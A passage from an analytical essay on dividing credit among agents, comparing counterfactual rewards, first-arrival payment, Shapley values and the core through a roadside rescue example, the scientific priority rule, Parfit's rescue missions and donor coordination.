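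Wolpert and Tumer distinguish an agent's reward, which reflects the system at a single moment, from its utility, which can depend on the agent's full history. In their bar experiments, each week's reward removes only the agent's choice for that week, so it would not account for anything the agent had done the week before to keep a rival out. This hardly matters in the bar problem, because the agents affect one another only indirectly, through small changes in each other's rewards, but it would matter for people or software agents that can lock one another out of a job.

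Even when the designer can model B, removing A's whole history makes the reward cover everything A has done, so A can't tell from it which of its acts was useful.

### Paying whoever arrives first

A designer can also get rid of the zero by using the order of arrival. Each helper receives the amount by which it improves on what was already there. If A arrives a minute before B, A's water raises the outcome from 0 to 10 and B's adds nothing, so A receives 10 and B receives 0. The payments always sum to the value of the outcome, since the rule counts each improvement once. (For the drum and the tool, it pays everything to whoever arrives last, because neither is any use until the other is there.)

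The problem is that this encourages the redundant trip that a counterfactual reward discouraged. Suppose A and B are equally likely to arrive first. If both go, each can expect 5, or 3 after costs, so neither wants to stay home. Three or four helpers would still expect to gain by setting out. With five, each expects 2 and breaks even, and their combined costs equal the full value of the rescue.

They also have reason to hurry. If A can give up 1 more to take a faster route and be sure of winning, its expected gain rises from 3 to 7. B can do the same, and if both do, they are again equally likely to win and each expects to gain only 2. The driver doesn't benefit from the extra speed unless she urgently needs the water.

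Science has a similar custom, the priority rule. Under Strevens's definition, which Rubin and Schneider quote in *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery*, scientists receive rewards only for what they achieve, whatever their effort or talent, and only the first discovery of something counts as an achievement. Strevens argues that the rule suits research because any success after the first usually brings society little extra benefit. Romero (2017), in *Novelty vs. Replicability*, explains the reasoning by contrasting the rule with a scheme that rewards every research program for its expected benefit. Because the priority rule rewards only the winner, more scientists join the programs most likely to succeed, which Strevens considers the more efficient division of labour.

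The race on the road can still be wasteful, because this defence concerns a different choice. Strevens takes the number of scientists as given and asks how they should divide themselves among projects, whereas A and B are deciding whether to make the trip at all. If trips succeed 90 per cent of the time, B's trip adds an expected 0.9, but B can expect 4.95 under first-arrival payment and will certainly go.

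Full credit for being first can also greatly exceed the difference the winner made. Dynomight's *Winner take all science* gives the example of DNA's structure. If Watson and Crick had never worked on it, Pauling, Franklin or someone else would soon have published it, so they only made the answer available somewhat earlier. Strevens could accept this, since on his account credit exists to direct effort and need not measure counterfactual impact.

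Kellogg Insight (2025) reports that Hill and Stein analysed more than 1,600 races to determine the structure of a protein. Papers that came second received 21 per cent fewer citations over five years, but were only 2.6 per cent less likely to be published. These rewards are much less unequal than the rule's 10 for one helper and 0 for the other. The competition still seems to do damage. According to SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, racing to publish first can lower the quality of the work, and publicly funded groups set up to map a wide range of proteins are less concerned with winning.

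*Competition for priority harms the reliability of science, but reforms can help*, by Tiokhin, Yan and Morgan, describes a simulation in which rewarding priority led scientists to run studies with smaller samples, making the findings less reliable. Increasing the reward for second-place results reduced the harm. The roadside figures suggest why this would reduce haste but not duplication. If the winner gets 7 and the runner-up 3, each helper still expects 5 when both go, so both still set out. But winning is now worth only 4 more than losing, so each has less reason to pay for the faster route.

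Romero objects to Strevens's premise that a second success adds little, because a published finding may be wrong and repeating the experiment is one way to find out. He cites a large project in which other researchers repeated published psychology studies and only about 39 per cent of the findings held up. He also cites the biotechnology company Amgen's attempt to repeat 53 landmark cancer studies, of which 11 per cent succeeded. Papers that failed Amgen's test had attracted about as many citations as those that passed. A replication is a backup, like B's trip when A's might fail. A rule that rewards only the first arrival gives it no credit, whereas Marge would give it some if someone could estimate how much it added.

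Credit for priority also gives rivals a reason to withhold useful information from one another, which is a mild form of obstruction. Strevens (2017), in *Scientific Sharing, Communism, and the Social Contract*, calls the priority rule a powerful disincentive to sharing, though he thinks scientists should be willing to accept a contract requiring everyone to share. Heesen (2017), in *Communism and the Incentive to Share in Science*, replies with a game-theoretic model in which scientists who care about credit can rationally share without such a contract. The disagreement shows that the incentive to withhold depends on the details of the race, such as whether a scientist can claim credit for partial results as she goes.

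Rubin and Schneider raise the more basic problem of how the community decides who was first. In their view, individual scientists usually credit whoever they hear about first, and prestige follows the majority. They simulated networks of 100 scientists in which two members independently made the same discovery and the news then spread. When one social group had entered the field earlier, its members won 42.3 per cent of the contests against the other group and lost 16.7 per cent, with the rest tied, although neither group was better at research. This advantage soon disappeared if the newer group grew to half the field. If the newer group remained a tenth of the field and people strongly preferred contacts from their own group, the advantage could last indefinitely.

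On the remote road, A and B arrive at the same moment, so neither can be rewarded for arriving first. We could toss a coin to decide who gets the 10, which would give each of them 5 on average, or use the Shapley value, which averages over both orders of arrival and gives each of them 5 for certain.

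## Splitting the credit by the Shapley value

To find the Shapley value for A and B, we list the possible orders of arrival, credit each agent with what it adds when it arrives, and average over the orders. There are two orders, and in each the first agent adds 10 and the second adds nothing, so each agent averages 5. The calculation doesn't use their actual order of arrival, so it doesn't matter that they arrived together.

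Lloyd Shapley proposed the general rule in his doctoral dissertation of 1953, according to Serrano (2007), in *Cooperative Games*. With n agents, agent i's share is

φ_i = Σ [|T|! (n − |T| − 1)! / n!] × [G(T and i) − G(T)]

The sum runs over every group T that leaves out i, including the empty group, and |T| is the number of agents in T. The first bracket is the fraction of all n! orders in which exactly the members of T arrive before i, since T's members can arrive in |T|! orders and the agents after i in (n − |T| − 1)! orders. The second bracket is what i adds in those orders.

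If each of n helpers brings enough water, helper i adds something only when i arrives first. The set T of earlier helpers is then empty and has weight (n − 1)!/n! = 1/n, so each helper receives 10/n.

### What the rule requires

The usual argument for this rule is that it alone satisfies a short list of conditions, or axioms. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value* credits them to Shapley himself. In their common form there are four:

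- Efficiency: the shares sum to the value of the outcome.
- Symmetry: two agents who would add the same amount to every group receive the same share.
- Null player: an agent who would add nothing to any group receives nothing.
- Additivity: if the agents take on two unconnected tasks, an agent's share of the combined value is the sum of its shares in each.

The counterfactual reward breaks only efficiency, because the individual rewards add up to too little for the two deliveries and too much for the drum and the tool. It still treats A and B alike, gives nothing to C, who is at home, and adds up correctly across unconnected tasks.

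A would add 10 if nobody else had come, so it is not a null player, even though its counterfactual contribution is 0. C is a null player because it never set out and so would add nothing to any group. The Shapley value therefore gives A 5 and C 0, whereas the counterfactual reward gives both 0.

Young (1982), in *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value Without Linearity*, reaches the rule from a different condition, that an agent's pay must not fall if what it adds to every group rises or stays the same. He proves that the Shapley value is the only rule that does this while treating equals equally and dividing the exact total. The counterfactual reward passes Young's condition as well, because it is simply what the agent adds to the group of everyone else, so adding up is again the only point on which the two rules part. (Young's proof covers games in which two groups never achieve less by merging,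 and the two deliveries are worth 10 + 10 apart but only 10 together. In that case no theorem is needed, since symmetry and efficiency already force a split of 5 and 5.)

The Shapley value ignores the order in which people actually contribute, which also removes a reason to delay. In one of Sempere's examples, Alice waits until Bob has given his $1,000 to the project that needs $2,000, then gives hers and claims all 15 units of good. Under the Shapley value, each of them gets credit for 7.5 units however long Alice waits.

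### The same 5 for surplus and indispensable help

The agents with the drum and the tool also receive 5 each. Whoever comes first adds 0 and whoever comes second adds 10, so the average is the same as for the two full deliveries. With two agents, the formula reduces to

φ_A = ½ G(A alone) + ½ [G(both) − G(B alone)]

A's Shapley value is the average of what A could do alone and A's counterfactual contribution. For the two deliveries it is half of 10 plus half of 0, and for the drum and the tool it is half of 0 plus half of 10, so A receives 5 in both cases. An agent who knows only that it received 5 can't tell whether the driver would have been fine or gone thirsty without it. The counterfactual reward does differ between the cases, since it is 0 for the deliveries and 10 for the drum and the tool.

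When trips can fail, the Shapley value still falls between what a helper adds alone and what the helper adds as a backup. If each helper has an independent 60 per cent chance of arriving, A adds 6 alone and 2.4 as a backup, so A's share is the average, 4.2. B's share is the same, and the two shares add up to the full expected value of 8.4.

### Too many helpers

Now suppose that the Shapley value is the agents' actual pay, and each trip costs 2.

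| | B helps | B stays home |
|---|---|---|
| A helps | 3, 3 | 8, 0 |
| A stays home | 0, 8 | 0, 0 |

Helping is now a dominant choice, meaning it is better whatever the other agent does. A gains 3 by going if B goes and 8 if B doesn't. So both agents go, and the outcome is worth 6 after costs, instead of the 8 they reach in equilibrium under counterfactual pay.

Adding more agents makes the waste worse.

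| Helpers who go | Each receives | Each keeps after costs | Total value minus costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| 2 | 5 | 3 | 6 |
| 3 | 3.33 | 1.33 | 4 |
| 4 | 2.50 | 0.50 | 2 |
| 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The fourth helper gains 0.50 by going, although its trip lowers the total from 4 to 2.

This happens because each newcomer takes some or all of its reward from the helpers already there. When B joins A, B receives 5 and adds nothing, and A's reward falls from 10 to 5. A third agent would receive 3.33, with 1.67 coming from A and 1.67 from B. If each trip succeeds 60 per cent of the time, B receives 4.2 for joining, of which 2.4 is value it adds and 1.8 comes from A's reward. The trip is worth making in this case, but B would have made it for much less.

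These payments equal each helper's average pay in a race that all are equally likely to win, so Shapley pay attracts as many people as the race does. It does at least remove the reason to hurry.

With two agents, helping is dominant when a trip costs less than 5. At exactly 5, an agent is indifferent about going if the other goes. At a cost between 5 and 10, an agent gains by going alone but loses by going if the other also goes, so in equilibrium exactly one of them goes, as under counterfactual pay. With n agents, helping is dominant only if the cost is below 10/n, so at a cost of 2 it is dominant for four agents but not for six.

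Identical agents who can't coordinate do badly even in the higher range. If a trip costs 6, each goes with a probability of 80 per cent, which makes going and staying home equally good. Staying home earns 0, so each agent averages 0. Since their payments sum to the value of the outcome, that value minus the cost of the trips must also average 0. Under counterfactual pay, each would go 40 per cent of the time, and the total after costs would average 1.6. But the driver is safer under Shapley pay, getting no water 4 per cent of the time, compared with 36 per cent under counterfactual pay.

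### Paying from a fixed budget

*Compensation Design* (Anagnostides, Bhawalkar and colleagues, 2026) studies a general version of this choice. A platform has a fixed budget, and contributors with private costs decide whether to opt in. The platform can divide its budget in proportion to Shapley values, or it can pay each contributor a fraction of the budget equal to their marginal contribution divided by the total value. The paper mostly considers cases where an extra contributor never lowers the total value but adds less the more people have already joined. That includes the two deliveries but excludes the drum and the tool, for which marginal pay would cost twice the budget.

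In these cases, marginal pay always has an equilibrium if everyone's cost is below the budget. The proof multiplies the value of the outcome by (1 − cost/budget) for each contributor who has joined. A contributor gains by joining or leaving exactly when this product rises. In the roadside game with a budget of 10, the product is 0 if nobody goes, 10 × 0.8 = 8 if one agent goes, and 10 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 6.4 if both go. If agents switch one at a time, and only when they gain, every switch raises the product. The product has only finitely many possible values, so the switching must stop, in this game with one helper.

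Shapley pay gives no such guarantee. Anagnostides and colleagues construct a case in which, whoever has joined, someone would do better by joining or leaving. The result surprised them because Shapley pay does guarantee an equilibrium in many related problems, where agents share the value they create instead of a fixed budget. This instability can't arise in the roadside game, where agents keep joining until their pay no longer covers a trip. But Anagnostides and colleagues judge a rule by the value the platform gets, so they would not count a second delivery as waste.

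The startup Parallel, which is building a search engine for AI agents, already pays publishers and other creators this way. Anagnostides and colleagues describe its scheme, Index, which bases payments on an estimate of the Shapley value of each source the agents use. If two sites supply the same fact and either would have been enough, marginal pay would give both nothing, while an exact Shapley payment would give each half. Splitting the payment is fairer if each site did the research, but it would also reward a third site for copying them.

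### The driver as a third player

So far only the helpers have shared the 10. But there is no rescue without someone to rescue, and we can count the driver as a player too. A group now achieves 10 if it contains the driver and at least one helper, and 0 otherwise. There are six possible orders:

| Order of joining | Driver adds | A adds | B adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver, A, B | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Driver, B, A | 0 | 0 | 10 |
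| A, driver, B | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| B, driver, A | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| A, B, driver | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| B, A, driver | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 6.67 | 1.67 | 1.67 |

The driver receives two-thirds of the total and each helper one-sixth. Sempere gets the same proportions for an organisation with one post and two interchangeable applicants. He suspects, without proving it, that with n applicants the organisation's fraction is (n − 1)/n. That formula fits his figure of 85.71 out of 100 for seven applicants, but not his figures for two and three. The correct fraction is n/(n + 1), because the organisation adds the full value unless it comes first, which happens in one in every n + 1 orders. With seven applicants it should receive 87.5.

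When the driver is also counted, a lone helper splits the 10 equally with her and keeps 3 after costs. If both helpers go, each receives 1.67 for a trip that costs 2, so the second helper stays home and the waste disappears. But because a lone helper receives only 5, nobody makes a trip that costs between 5 and 10, even though it would be worth making.

The core, another concept from the same branch of game theory, gives the helpers even less. It is the set of divisions that no subgroup can improve on by leaving and sharing what it can produce alone. Suppose the driver gets 8 and each helper gets 1. The driver and A then have 9 between them, but they can produce 10 without B, so they do better by dropping B and sharing B's 1. The same argument rules out any division that gives either helper something. The core therefore contains only one division, in which the driver gets 10 and A and B get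 nothing.

We would expect this from competition between perfect substitutes. If B asks for 1, A can offer to come for less, and B can undercut A in turn. If we subtract the cost of the trip from what each group achieves, the bidding stops when the driver pays one helper exactly 2. Serrano presents a theorem that every competitive outcome lies in the core, so if the core contains only one division, a competitive market can produce only that division.

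The core also explains the helpers' zeros in a way that the two-player version could not. Nobody in the core can receive more than their counterfactual contribution, because the others would then do better without them. Here those contributions are 10 for the driver, 0 for A and 0 for B, which sum to the total, so each person must receive exactly their contribution. If we leave the driver out, the core is empty, because A and B can each achieve 10 alone and would each insist on all of it. For the drum and the tool, again without the driver, the core contains every division of the 10 that gives neither agent less than zero. The core therefore distinguishes surplus help from indispensable help, but it does not determine how to divide the 10 when both agents are indispensable.

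Serrano treats the core as a prediction of what people will agree to when they can freely form groups, and the Shapley value as a standard for what they ought to receive. As a standard, the core looks harsh, because a little competition can reduce a helper's share to nothing. With 100 stranded drivers and 101 helpers who can each reach one driver, every helper gets 0 although only one of them is surplus. As a prediction, the core assumes that the driver can make the helpers compete, which is doubtful if she is thirsty and they are friends. If A and B agree to act as one, the core allows any division between the pair and the driver, and the Shapley value gives the pair 5 instead of 3.33.

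The Shapley value therefore depends on whom we count as a separate player. Sempere imagines an Indian state that vaccinates 30 per cent of its ten million people, and a charity whose reminders raise this to 35 per cent. If the government counts as one player, the charity's share is 250,000 vaccinations, half of the increase. If the government counts as ten agencies, all of them necessary, the charity's share drops to about 45,000, although nobody has acted differently. We face a similar choice about the driver. An organisation that creates a post has done something to earn its two-thirds, but it would be odd to give a stranded driver most of the credit for her own rescue, so her 6.67 makes more sense as the part of the benefit she keeps.

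### Adding up against aligned incentives

*Optimal Price of Anarchy in Cost-Sharing Games* (2019) formally contrasts the two rules for shared costs, and the same contrast holds for benefits. Shapley shares sum to the system's total, which economists call being budget-balanced. The counterfactual reward gives each agent its marginal contribution, so when an agent changes its own act, its reward changes by the same amount as the total. We can call this property aligned incentives.

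No rule can both align incentives and balance the budget in the two-helper case. Suppose neither agent receives anything if both stay home. If A alone goes, the outcome rises by 10, so aligned incentives require A's pay to rise by 10, which leaves 0 for B. If B then joins, the outcome stays at 10, so B's pay must stay at 0. Starting with B alone, the same steps show that A must also receive 0 when both go. Their payments then sum to 0, but a budget-balanced rule has to pay out 10.

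Transferring money between them at the start doesn't help either. If A receives 1 and B pays 1 when nobody goes, the same steps give A 1 and B −1 when both go, which still sums to 0. For the drum and the tool, each agent's arrival raises the outcome by 10 when the other is there, so aligned incentives would require payments totaling 20. Someone outside the pair has to keep the surplus when the payments sum to 0 and cover the deficit when they sum to 20.

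A less demanding requirement is that the best outcome be an equilibrium. Some budget-balanced rules meet it when trips cost 2. One pays A the full 10 whenever A goes, and pays B only if A stays home. A then goes, B has no reason to follow, and the total is 8. But if A's trip costs 6, A still goes and keeps 4, although it would be better for B to go instead. Another rule splits the 10 equally between the two agents, whether or not each one helped. One agent will then go, because its share of 5 covers the trip. In a group of six, however, each share is 1.67, which is less than the trip costs, so nobody goes.

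Marden and Wierman (2009), in *Overcoming limitations of game-theoretic distributed control*, prove that this difficulty is general. No budget-balanced rewards can guarantee that the best outcome is an equilibrium. They avoid the problem by letting the rewards depend on additional information, which they call a state. In the road example, the state might be a record of whose turn it is, so that the designer could pay the full 10 to the agent on duty and nothing to anyone who joins it.

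Without such a record, each rule gives a different guarantee. Marden and Roughgarden explain in *Generalized Efficiency Bounds In Distributed Resource Allocation* that marginal-contribution pay always makes the best outcome an equilibrium, but generally allows worse equilibria too. In the allocation problems they study, Shapley pay guarantees that an equilibrium exists, though it may not be the best outcome. In the roadside game, for example, the only equilibrium under Shapley pay has both agents making the trip.

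Which property matters more depends on whether anyone needs the shares to add up. *Multiagent Maximum Coverage Problems* (2017) argues that requiring them to add up is unwarranted when we design rewards for software agents, and that dropping the requirement allows better performance. That is convincing for a training signal, but two charities that publish their impact, or two partners who divide a firm's profit, can't drop it.

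### Computing the value

The counterfactual reward takes little arithmetic. For n agents, we need the values of the actual outcome and of n imagined outcomes, in each of which one agent is removed. For the exact Shapley value, we generally need the values of all 2^n possible groups, which is about a million for 20 agents and more than a billion for 30.

Marden and Roughgarden note that the Shapley value becomes an equal share when only the number of helpers matters and not who they are, so for n identical deliveries we only need to divide the total by n. Otherwise, we can estimate it by averaging over some randomly drawn orders. For ten redundant helpers whose true shares are 1 each, an estimate from 100 random orders would typically be off by about 0.3.

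Sampling doesn't help us find out what each group would have achieved. To pay A and B, we have to know what would have happened if A had gone alone, if B had gone alone and if neither had gone. With ten helpers there are 1,024 cases, nearly all of which never occurred. Rethink Priorities found with donors that estimates of even a single counterfactual are unreliable.

A designer who wants the rewards to add up may not be able to avoid this work by choosing another rule. In *Overcoming the Limitations of Utility Design for Multiagent Systems*, Marden and Wierman (2013) prove that guaranteeing an equilibrium requires computing a Shapley value when rewards are budget-balanced, scalable and local, which means that an agent's reward depends only on information about the tasks it has chosen.

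## Whether a share of the credit should guide choice

Sempere recommends using the Shapley value to guide decisions as well as to divide credit. In his first post on the subject, he advises donors to choose the option that gives them the largest Shapley value rather than the largest counterfactual contribution. This advice resembles the first of Parfit's five mistakes, the share-of-the-total view, which credits each member of a group with an equal share of what the group achieves.

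### Parfit's two rescue missions

In the First Rescue Mission, rising water has trapped a hundred miners, and a lift will bring them up if four people stand on a platform to provide the weight. You could join three others there, or go elsewhere and save ten people by yourself. If you go elsewhere, a fifth person will take your place.

Parfit first supposes that all five of you go to the platform. Your share is then 100/5 = 20 lives, which is more than 10, so the view tells you to join. But the other four would have saved the miners without you, and the ten people die for nothing. (If the fifth person stays away when you join, your share is 25 and the advice is just as bad.)

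We could revise the view by subtracting from your share whatever your arrival takes from the others' shares. The other four would have had 25 lives each without you and have 20 each with you, so you reduce their total by 4 × 5 = 20, and your revised share is 20 − 20 = 0. The revised view correctly implies that you should save the ten.

In the Second Rescue Mission, the hundred will die unless you and three others all join, but you could instead save fifty other people on your own. Your share of the joint rescue is 25, and joining doesn't reduce anyone else's share, so even on the revised view you should save the fifty. Fifty more people would then die than if you had joined. To get the right answer, we also have to count what you add to the others' shares. The others would save nobody without you and have 25 each if you join, so your total is 25 + 75 = 100.

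Each of the four rescuers now gets 100, and Parfit says that this is no longer a share-of-the-total view. Your own share plus the change in everyone else's shares equals the change in the total, which is your counterfactual contribution.

Splitting credit equally also makes the advice depend on who counts as a participant. *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* (2026) compares paying $100 to a person who delivers life-saving medicine with paying $100 to a robot that does the same. The patient lives either way, but on the share-of-the-total view the robot is twice as good a use of the money, because you don't have to split the credit with it.

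### The Shapley value on the same missions

Unlike an equal share, the Shapley value accounts for what you would add to smaller groups, so its result in Parfit's cases depends on what we assume you would do in those groups.

Suppose your plan is fixed, so that if you choose the platform, you stand on it even when too few others come. In the first mission, your Shapley value is 20 if you join, because the five of you are interchangeable, and 10 if you go elsewhere, because you save ten people whoever else is around. In the second, it is 25 if you join and 50 if you go elsewhere. These figures match the equal shares, so the Shapley value gives the same two wrong answers.

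Sempere (2020), in *Shapley values II*, uses a different model, in which every group makes good use of you. In the first mission, you and fewer than three others save ten people, because you go off alone, and any group of four saves the hundred. The full group of five saves 110 if you go elsewhere and 100 if you join. You are equally likely to come first, second, third, fourth or fifth in the order, so going elsewhere gives you

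(10 + 10 + 10 + 100 + 10)/5 = 28

If you join, the last 10 becomes 0 and your share is 26. In the second mission, every incomplete group that includes you saves fifty. Your share is (50 + 50 + 50 + 100)/4 = 62.5 if you join and 50 if you go elsewhere.

| Your choice | Lives saved in all | Equal share | Shapley value, plan fixed | Shapley value, Sempere's model | Counterfactual contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
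| First mission: join | 100 | 20 | 20 | 26 | 0 |
| First mission: save the ten | 110 | 10 | 10 | 28 | 10 |
| Second mission: join | 100 | 25 | 25 | 62.5 | 100 |
| Second mission: save the fifty | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Sempere concludes that the Shapley value works for both missions, and in his model it does. But your choice affects only one number in that model, the value of the full group, which enters your Shapley value with a weight of 1/n for n players. Ten more lives raise your Shapley value by 10/5 = 2 in the first mission, and fifty more raise it by 50/4 = 12.5 in the second. Your Shapley value therefore goes up exactly when the total does, so you can compare the totals without calculating any shares.

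We could also treat the other rescuers' plans as fixed, which leaves you as the only player. A single player's Shapley value is their counterfactual contribution, so this version gives the last column of the table. Parfit's objection is therefore decisive against the Shapley value with fixed plans. The other two versions avoid it, but only because they rank your options by the total number of lives saved.

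### Donors who displace one another

Sempere's case for shares begins with double counting. Suppose that saving a life requires a donor to give $5,000, a charity to spend it, the charity evaluator GiveWell to research the charity, and the philosopher Peter Singer to popularise it. All four are necessary, so if each spent $5,000, each could claim to have saved a whole life for that amount, even though the life cost $20,000 in total. Shapley values credit each with a quarter of a life, which gives the correct price of $20,000 per life. This is useful to anyone planning the whole effort, but a donor who finds the other three steps already paid for does save a life with the next $5,000.

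His example of redundant donors is closer to the two deliveries. The Against Malaria Foundation (AMF) spends $1 million on bed nets. If it had spent nothing, the British government's aid department, DFID, would have put $500,000 into the nets. DFID instead spends that money on something half as valuable. Measured in dollars' worth of nets, the groups achieve:

| Who takes part | Value |
|---|---|
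| Neither | 0 |
| AMF only | 1,000,000 |
| DFID only | 500,000 |
| Both | 1,000,000 + 250,000 = 1,250,000 |

AMF's counterfactual contribution is 1,250,000 − 500,000 = 750,000, and DFID's is 1,250,000 − 1,000,000 = 250,000. These sum to 1,000,000, so 250,000 of the 1,250,000 total is credited to neither. AMF's Shapley value is the average of what it achieves alone and what it adds to DFID, (1,000,000 + 750,000)/2 = 875,000. DFID's is (500,000 + 250,000)/2 = 375,000. The two Shapley values sum to the full 1,250,000.

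Suppose AMF could spend its million on another project worth 800,000. DFID would then buy nets, and the total would be 800,000 + 500,000 = 1,300,000, which is 50,000 more than if AMF stayed with the nets. AMF would make the right choice by comparing the 800,000 with its counterfactual contribution to the nets, which is 750,000. If it used its Shapley value of 875,000 instead, it would stay with the nets. The Shapley value is an average of two cases, one with DFID and one without, but DFID is present when AMF makes its choice.

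Sempere also considers a version in which DFID can spend its money only on nets and AMF buys them first. DFID's Shapley value is then 250,000, although it has bought no nets. By the same calculation, B would get 5 in the preemption case, although it turned back when it saw the full can. We might want to reward B for being available, but that is different from crediting B with supplying the driver's water.

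Sempere goes further and claims that if every agent maximises its Shapley value per dollar, the whole group does as much good as it can. His proof is informal, and the claim can fail when help is redundant. Suppose two donors have $1,000 each, and two projects need $1,000 each, the first worth 10 and the second worth 4. If both donors fund the first project, each has a Shapley value of 5, and neither will switch to the second for a value of 4. The total is then 10, although it would have been 14 if each donor had funded a different project.

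### When everyone waits for everyone else

His claim is more plausible where people need each other. Twenty people can each either join a project that needs all of them and is worth 100 in total, or work alone and produce 10. If each expects the others to join, each one's counterfactual contribution is 100 from joining and 10 from working alone, so they all join and achieve 100. If they maximise their Shapley values instead, each compares a share of 5 in the project with 10 from working alone, so they work separately and achieve 200.

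Switching helps only if all twenty do it. If one person leaves while the other nineteen stay, the total falls from 100 to 10. On Parfit's map they are on a lower peak, and choosing by Shapley value would lead each of them to leave it whether or not the others do.

The 2026 post considers a similar objection, in which all four people in the Second Rescue Mission could save fifty lives alone. If the others would give up the joint rescue once you left, leaving raises the total from 100 to 200, so the counterfactual comparison favors leaving. If they would stay regardless, leaving lowers the total from 100 to 50, so the comparison favors staying. (The post gives these last figures as 200 and 100, double the correct ones.) The comparison is right in both cases. But the post concludes too quickly that this dissolves the problem, because four people who correctly expect one another to stay will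 all stay, and a hundred people they could have saved will die.

Predicting other people's reactions does solve the problem when they act in turn. In *Counterfactual credit assignment*, Alice presses a red or a green button, and Bob sees her choice before making his own. Two reds save three chickens, and each green saves two. Alice assumes Bob will press red whatever she does, so she presses red. Bob then does the same, and they save three chickens instead of four. If she had pressed green, Bob would have pressed green too, because a single red saves none.

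### When someone has already committed

The philosopher Toby Ord replied to Sempere's first post with a case in which the other person's choice really is fixed. Bob has already paid his half of a joint project, which is worth 15 if completed. Alice can complete it or spend her $1,000 on something worth 10. Her Shapley value is still 7.5 for completing the project and 10 for the alternative, so if she maximizes it, she wastes Bob's money and leaves the world 5 worse off. Ord suggested applying the Shapley value only to people whose decisions are still open, and treating everyone else as part of the environment.

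Sempere replies that this invites manipulation. If Bob knows that Alice always completes whatever he has started, he can commit early to his favourite project and draw her money away from better ones. Sempere therefore prefers a decision theory on which Alice chooses a policy, taking into account that others may predict it.

If Alice is known to complete Bob's project, they achieve 15. If she is known to refuse, a Bob who responds to incentives will fund something else, and they achieve 10 + 10 = 20. A stubborn Bob will pay into the project anyway, and they achieve only the 10 from Alice's alternative. Refusing is therefore better on average if there is more than a 50 per cent chance that her policy would deter him. This is a good reason for Alice to think about her reputation, but not to maximise her share of the credit, because the calculation compares the two policies by the difference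 they make.

Manheim sides with Sempere in *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals*. He objects that effective altruists prefer other people's money to pay for things, so that their own can make a difference elsewhere. 80,000 Hours' *The value of coordination* observes that, on a simple counterfactual analysis, each donor should try to be the donor of last resort. It suggests that donors instead contribute a fair share to every charity worth funding. 80,000 Hours' *Doing good together* adds that someone who takes an opportunity another member of the community would have taken frees that member for other work, and that we should count this too.

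Manheim's main example is Covid vaccine development. Suppose three teams each have an independent 50 per cent chance of success. Each then has a 12.5 per cent chance of being the only one to succeed. These chances sum to 37.5 per cent, but the chance that at least one team succeeds is 87.5 per cent. He worries that funders who rely on the lower figures might fund nobody.

A commenter answers that the 12.5 per cent assumes the other two teams are trying. If they dropped out, the remaining team's figure would be 50 per cent. The teams could talk to each other and decide how many should go ahead. Shapley values might lead them to the wrong number, as the commenter shows with a vaccine worth 8 and a cost of 2 per team:

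| Teams that try | Expected value | Total after costs | Each team's Shapley value after costs | Added by the last team after its cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 7 | 1 | 0.33 | −1 |

All three teams have positive Shapley values, so all three go ahead, and the total falls from 2 to 1. Another commenter argues more generally that maximising your own Shapley value could mean doing completely redundant work for the credit. On this view, Shapley values can be used to apportion credit for what people have done, and perhaps to help donors judge a track record, but not to decide what to fund. Manheim eventually agreed that they were the wrong tool. He also complained, fairly, that advising people to model counterfactuals better just amounts to telling them to get the right answer.

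### Benefits that come in steps

The estimates are especially hard to make when a small contribution can have either no effect or a huge one. Côté and Steuwer (2022), in *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism*, argue that charity evaluators usually rely on "myopic marginalism", predicting what the next dollar will do from what earlier dollars did. This works for bed nets, because one more net does about as much good as the last, but it fails for "lumpy" benefits, which arrive in large steps. If it takes two people to lift a lump of hardened magma from a field, the first worker achieves nothing, and a farmer who extrapolates from this will never hire a second.

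When only one family abandons a custom such as footbinding or female genital mutilation, it damages its daughter's marriage prospects, so families conform even though they would all be better off if the custom ended. Once enough families have stopped, the others no longer gain by conforming, and they soon stop too. Footbinding lasted for a thousand years but ended within a generation once a large enough minority gave it up. A campaign may therefore show no benefit until it persuades the last family needed to form that minority, so its past results are a poor guide to what the next donation will do.

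Côté and Steuwer say that the Shapley value would solve the problem in principle, because it considers what groups of every size would achieve. But to calculate it, we would have to know where the tipping point is, and nobody does. Past cases don't help much, because only China practised footbinding, and the tipping point for another custom may depend on local religion or attitudes.

They are right about the missing information, but even with it, the farmer would not need Shapley values. She only has to compare the value of clearing the field with the wages of two workers. Shares could mislead her. If three workers turn up, each has a Shapley value of a third of a lump, so at low wages all three would seem worth hiring, although two are enough.

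A donor who decides by expected difference must estimate the chance that the next contribution will be decisive and multiply it by the benefit. Parfit uses this method for voting. If one vote has a one in a hundred million chance of deciding a presidential election, and the better candidate would benefit two hundred million Americans, a vote is worth twice the average American's gain, minus the burden of voting. For a campaign against a custom, we have no comparable estimate of the chance. If all we know is that the tipping point is equally likely to be any number of families from 1 to N, each place in the sequence has a 1/N chance of being decisive. The expected difference is then the benefit divided by N, the same as an equal share. This agreement results from how little we know about the tipping point and doesn't make either measure reliable.

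### Deciding by the difference, crediting by shares

One compromise is to choose actions by the difference they are expected to make, then divide the credit into shares. This would settle part of the argument in the 2026 post, which accuses the philosopher Leif Wenar of Parfit's first mistake. Wenar asked whether a donor deserves all the credit for saving a Malawian boy from malaria, given that other people developed the nets and the boy's mother chose to use one. A reader replied that Wenar was discussing how to assign credit, whereas Parfit's argument is about what to do. A donor who accepts only part of the credit can still be right that the boy would have died without the donation.

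The compromise also gives sensible results in the road case. If B knows that A is on the way, B stays home. If both set out without knowing about each other, each gets 5 afterwards, and neither has acted foolishly.

The difficulty is that people can foresee how others will assign the credit. Suppose A cares about the total after costs, but also about its own credit, and values each unit of credit as much as w units of good. B is already going. If A goes too, the total is 6 and A gets 5 in credit. If A stays home, the total is 8 and A gets nothing. A will make the redundant trip if

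6 + 5w > 8, so w > 0.4

The compromise therefore still works if A cares mainly about the driver, but it may fail for a charity whose next grant depends on the impact it reports. In the Second Rescue Mission, the effect is reversed. You compare 100 + 25w with 50 + 50w and abandon the joint rescue if w is more than 2.

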